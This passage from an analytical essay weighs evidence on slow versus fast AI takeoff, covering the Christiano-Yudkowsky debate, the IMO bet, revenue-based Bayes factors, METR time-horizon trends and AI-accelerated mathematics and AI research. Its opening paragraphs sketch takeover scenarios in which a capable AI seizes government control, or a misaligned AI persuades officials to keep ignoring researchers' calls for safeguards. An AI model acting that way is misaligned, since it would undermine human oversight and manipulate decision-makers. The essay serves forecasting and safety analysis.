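He reasons that advances in AI would cause both events, but not necessarily the same advances, and not with the same delay. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and automating many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than human workers. Gaining control of a government might take a single very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI with the wrong goals might need even less. If only a small group of researchers is calling for more safeguards,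 the AI just has to help persuade those in power to keep ignoring them.

The two tests can therefore give opposite answers. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI soon outwits its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This would count as slow under Christiano's test, although people had almost no time to react. In another scenario, which would count as fast, profitable AI products and small accidents alarm everyone for years, but companies take so long to adopt the technology that output later shoots up all at once.

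Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by the conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff would be slower to the extent that small failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, people are worried, many projects are close to the front, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer than Christiano's test to the reasons people care about takeoff speed, but they are vague, as Kokotajlo admitted. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the conditions had been met, whereas Christiano's test can be checked.

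He used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. If AI resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution, the equivalent of those conquests could be over before economists notice faster growth.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied with population estimates, a rough guide to output in that period. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while the world's population growth rate doubled from 0.09% to 0.18%. Growth was therefore already unusually fast by historical standards during the conquests, at least in one of the conquering countries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

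He also put his argument to Christiano, who still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano reasoned that companies would develop AI products much faster than past products, so they could put each system to work in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. That answers the worry about slow factories and legacy institutions only if customers can adopt new systems as quickly as developers can build them.

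## How the takeoff predictions have fared since 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length in the autumn of 2021. The five years of AI progress since then can test whether the people who had come to expect slow takeoff by 2018 or 2019 were right, at least where the two sides made different predictions. That progress can't explain why they came to expect it, because it happened afterward.

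### The debate of 2021

Christiano expected AI to develop the way computers, aircraft, cars and solar panels did. The first versions of these technologies do little, and by the time they matter, a whole industry is improving them in many small steps. He thought deep learning had already reached that stage, because large sums were being invested and, increasingly, a new idea helped only as much as a modest increase in model size. He therefore expected large AI revenues, heavy investment and eventually faster economic growth, all before AGI.

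Yudkowsky thought of AGI as a single invention that starts to work one day, like the Wright brothers' aircraft. He did not expect weaker AI to have much effect on world output, because output is the sum of so many products, each with its own bottlenecks, that a great improvement in one hardly changes the total. Christiano objected that on this view AI would resemble nuclear weapons and almost no other technology. Yudkowsky agreed that he expected AGI to be different, and said that otherwise he would not worry about it so much more than about coal or viruses.

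They also disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo had been, so Christiano estimated during the conversation how far ahead of the trend it was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength. DeepMind put its strongest system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five. That put it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten to account for extra hardware and a rating method that overrates systems trained against themselves. His initial estimate had been five or six years, but ten is enough for AI Impacts to count it as a discontinuity. He defended his view by arguing that hardly anyone had been investing in Go, so easy gains remained. He expected far fewer such jumps in areas where companies spend heavily.

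Christiano offered to bet on any subject in AI, science or technology. If Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were common, he should give them higher probabilities than Christiano did. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each of five unrelated surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%. If none happened, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4.

Yudkowsky replied that their views made almost the same predictions until shortly before the end. Both would extrapolate a straight line where they had one. He expected some trends to break but did not claim to know which, and he cared more about what AI could do than about how much money it made. They discussed machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars without agreeing on terms. Around the same time, Yudkowsky guessed very tentatively that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial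 product. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most people still can't buy a car that drives itself everywhere, so even this guess is hard to score.

Yudkowsky also listed three events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model before the main danger had passed. He did expect the economy to double that quickly, but Yudkowsky could win a bet against it only when the world was about to end, when the money would be of little use to him.

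The debate moved some readers towards fast takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the Metaculus forecast for a slow takeoff fell by about 4% afterwards. In a small reader survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). These readers had seen new arguments but hardly any new results, so arguments could still change people's views on takeoff in 2021, as they had in 2018.

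### The Olympiad bet

The only bet Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to make was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest of six hard problems for the world's best school students. Christiano first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. He raised his estimate to 8% after checking how often four correct solutions had been enough for gold in past contests. Yudkowsky heard that Metaculus forecasters were also at about 8% and said his own estimate was at least 16%.

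Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the students. The stake was reputation. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2 (16/8), while no gold would favour Christiano's by only about 1.1 (92/84).

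Yudkowsky won the bet in the last of its four years. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that contest coordinators gave DeepMind's answers 35 points out of 42. DeepMind's system read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5 hours allowed. A prediction market on the question later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a commenter noted that Christiano had confirmed the result.

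Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in one of those years, and this forecast did better. Neither company's system solved problem 6 in 2025, the hardest by his rule. The students' time limits applied, so DeepMind's 2024 system would not have qualified on any problem that took it days.

Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 2.3. He thought a win would suggest that takeoff depends more on how much effort people put into a problem than on smooth scaling. Yet in the same post he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, had little economic value and had almost no past trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about continuity in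 crowded and profitable fields. These reservations are hard to reconcile with a Bayes factor as large as 2.3. One commenter believed that most people who worked in deep learning would have given a probability even higher than 16%, which suggests that Christiano's 8% came partly from unfamiliarity with the subject.

The medal itself was a small advance. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, although experts had to translate the problems for them and the computation took two to three days. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 result was mainly a gain in reliability. It uses difficulty ratings by the American team's coach, Evan Chen, who rates the hardest problems 50. The systems solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. An earlier version of DeepMind's system had already solved a problem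 rated 30 in another contest. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

Christiano had written that one of the four contests would probably be quite easy, and that most of the chance of a gold medal came from that possibility. Because he had already allowed for this kind of luck, the bet shows that he underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It gives only slight support to fast takeoff.

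### What AI revenue implies

In 2023 Christiano suggested testing the predictions by how much general AI systems earn a year before economic growth becomes explosive. The figure should be tens of trillions of dollars if takeoff is slow and lower if it is fast, though supporters of fast takeoff rarely say how much lower. For fast takeoff, he gave a range from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, and assigned each tenfold step within it the same probability.

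The range contains six tenfold steps. Slow takeoff implies that revenue will pass all of them. Under fast takeoff, there is a one-in-six chance that takeoff begins during any particular step. When revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, it has passed two of the six, so the fast hypothesis had only a 4/6 chance of getting this far. The Bayes factor in favour of slow takeoff is therefore 6/4, or 1.5. At $100 billion it is 6/2, or 3. For a yearly revenue of R dollars, the general formula is

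factor = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

The result depends on where the range begins and ends. The table compares Christiano's range with two others that came up in the discussion.

| Yearly AI revenue | $10 million to $10 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $1 billion to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $10 billion | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| $20 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
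| $100 billion | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| $1 trillion | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner. This forecast was good, if slightly low. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. By Christiano's formula, $20 billion multiplies the odds of slow takeoff by 2.2, which would raise a 30% belief in it to 49%. The true factor is higher because of rivals' sales and another year of growth. If the whole industry has passed $100 billion a year, the 30% belief should rise to 56%.

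Steven Byrnes, who expected a fast takeoff from a different kind of AI, objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano was testing. He did not think language models were early versions of AGI, so he could not use his belief in fast takeoff to predict their revenue, just as a physicist cannot use conservation of energy to predict how quickly tritium decays. He would forecast their revenue from the size of the markets they could enter, and no revenue figure would count against his view of AGI.

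Christiano replied that Byrnes's view did imply something about revenue. If systems short of AGI transform the world first, takeoff is slow, whatever happens when AGI arrives. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect annual revenue from those systems to stay below some level, perhaps $10 trillion. Christiano accepted that Byrnes could predict that they would become about as important as the internet and then level off. But he argued that Byrnes should then say where he expected revenue to plateau, and become somewhat less confident in his view as revenue passed the lower levels he had considered plausible.

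Byrnes thought the lower candidates had never been credible. People spend about $60 billion a year on translation, he said, and everyone had known for decades that software could do some of that work. He argued that a billion dollars of AI revenue was therefore a safe prediction on any view and could not favour one over another. Christiano replied that nobody could have been sure in advance that deep learning would handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers, and that revenue was a fair measure of how widely useful it had become.

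Christiano was right that fast takeoff limits the impact of earlier AI. But a range that starts at $10 million fits the idea of a secret project in a basement much better than it fits Byrnes's view, for which the range could reasonably start at $1 billion or higher. On the third range in the table, revenue of $100 billion gives a factor of only 1.7. If Byrnes put nearly all his probability on a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, as Christiano acknowledged he might, he would learn almost nothing from today's revenue.

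This evidence also accumulates in only one direction. Christiano compared it to a disagreement about when the world will end, in which Alice names the last possible day and Bob thinks every day up to then is equally likely. Each day the world doesn't end counts slightly against Bob. People in a world heading for a fast takeoff at $1 trillion of revenue would likewise see the factor in favour of slow takeoff climb to 6 just before the fast takeoff began.

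### The arguments of 2025

In 2025 several people discussed the old predictions under posts by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI. Shlegeris thought some early claims about fast takeoff looked wrong in hindsight. His main example was an old essay in which Yudkowsky placed a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of possible intelligence. Readers often took this to mean that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once.

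Someone pointed out that the essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, not how long AI would take to cross the human range. Shlegeris agreed that he had read it carelessly. Yudkowsky then said he had indeed been wrong about how long going from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein would take. This is the clearest concession we found from the leading advocate of fast takeoff, but it concerns the approach to superintelligence and doesn't change his view of what follows.

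One reader thought it was too early to call the old predictions of fast takeoff mistaken. The reader wrote that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and that two of them had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad eight months later. A former MIRI employee replied that people there had expected a far more abrupt change, with AI going from hardly any intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

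Another participant recalled the blogger Scott Alexander's illustration of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is about as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and begun to build a ring around the sun. The proof has now happened, but progress towards it was slower than in his example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the hypothesis with the company's internal models on 20 November 2026. That was 16 months after the Olympiad medals and six and a half years after GPT-3 learned to add two-digit numbers.

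A participant who had reread part of the 2021 debate thought Christiano looked mildly better overall. Christiano had expected more revenue and investment before AGI, and smoother progress in programming. Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet but had mostly avoided confident predictions, which made him hard to grade.

Others thought the predictions could not be tested yet. World output had not doubled in four years or in one, and AI had no visible effect on it, so takeoff had not begun by Christiano's definition. Someone answered that takeoff had started, because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics, but that its abilities were more uneven than people had expected. The reply was that this would be awkward for Christiano, who had predicted that very powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. If takeoff had begun by 2025, it had begun in a fairly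 ordinary world, which he would call fast takeoff.

In another exchange, a commenter who expected a fast takeoff admitted the smoothness of progress so far had been "mildly surprising" to him. But he said the debate had always been about what happens once AI can do AI research and improve itself, and he could not remember anyone making strong predictions about the period before that. He offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's main predictions would turn out false, because AI was growing much faster than the economic value it produced.

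He was right about where the main dispute lay, but wrong that the earlier period had no bearing on it. Christiano's essay was largely about that period, and mild surprise at smooth progress implies that smoothness was likelier under the rival view, which would justify a small update towards slow takeoff.

His opponent in the exchange could not imagine a magical threshold between AI doing 99.99% of his work and AI doing all of it. But research could speed up explosively without such a threshold if AI went quickly from doing a fifth of the work, which makes research 1.25 times as fast, to doing 99.99% of it, which makes research 10,000 times as fast.

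### Time horizons and open problems in 2026

Two data sets from late 2026 can show whether progress in AI's abilities has followed a steady trend, sped up or jumped. The first, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are in software.

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Reaching 27 hours would have taken 33 months instead of 20, so the best models are about 13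 months ahead of the old trend.

Progress accelerated enough that a forecast extending the old trend would have been off by more than a year, but no single model raised the horizon far above earlier models. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is not much use here, because a jump of that size would multiply the horizon by ten billion.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend could still be biased if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which would make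 those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The second data set looks much more like a jump. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples can be easier than proofs, but among the top 300 problems they made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

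Progress on this list was discontinuous, and AI Impacts' method can express the jump in years. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so 32 in half a year puts mathematics at least 33 years ahead of a straight-line trend. Even at the pace of the best earlier year, 32 solutions would have taken eight years.

Other lists give a different baseline. Quanta Magazine reports that a public website changed the status of 111 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of these were old solutions that had been rediscovered. At that rate, 32 solutions would take about six months. The two lists are not really comparable, because most of Erdős's problems are much more obscure than the Riemann hypothesis, but they show how much the size of a jump depends on which problems one counts.

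There was only a little warning. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* judged that mathematics had probably sped up but that the change was hard to measure. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but these counts didn't measure the papers' value. Less than four months later, djbinder could find no precedent in the history of science for what had happened.

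Both data sets can be right. A proof, like the 100-step job described earlier, fails if any step does, so AI can suddenly start to prove hard theorems while its error rate falls steadily. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this would happen. He said that people would always be able to find a smooth line underneath a sudden change, but that they could not have used the line to predict when the change would come. Nobody seems to have predicted from METR's graph in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in November 2026.

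Christiano can reply that he predicted smooth progress in the things people pay for, and that almost nobody pays for theorems. He gave the same reason in 2022 for not reading much into the Olympiad. This is a fair defence of his view of the economy, but an AI that suddenly became good at something dangerous might not make much money beforehand either. The jump in mathematics is therefore moderate evidence against relying on smooth progress to provide a warning.

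### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

The most direct test of the old disagreement is whether AI that is mediocre at improving AI came before AI that is great at it, and how long the mediocre stage lasts. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that AI abilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

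If the finding is correct, Christiano was right that the mediocre stage would exist. Yudkowsky had also allowed for such a stage but thought it might last a month or an hour. It has already lasted longer.

The time left before superintelligence may still be too short for a slow takeoff. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2021 she was among those who reconciled slow takeoff with ordinary economic growth by expecting AGI later.

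Suppose that extrapolation is right, and superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and doubles world output during 2028. The takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027. If output grew by about 3% a year for the first three of those years, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027. Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore now requires either several more years before superintelligence or an economy that takes years to respond to it.
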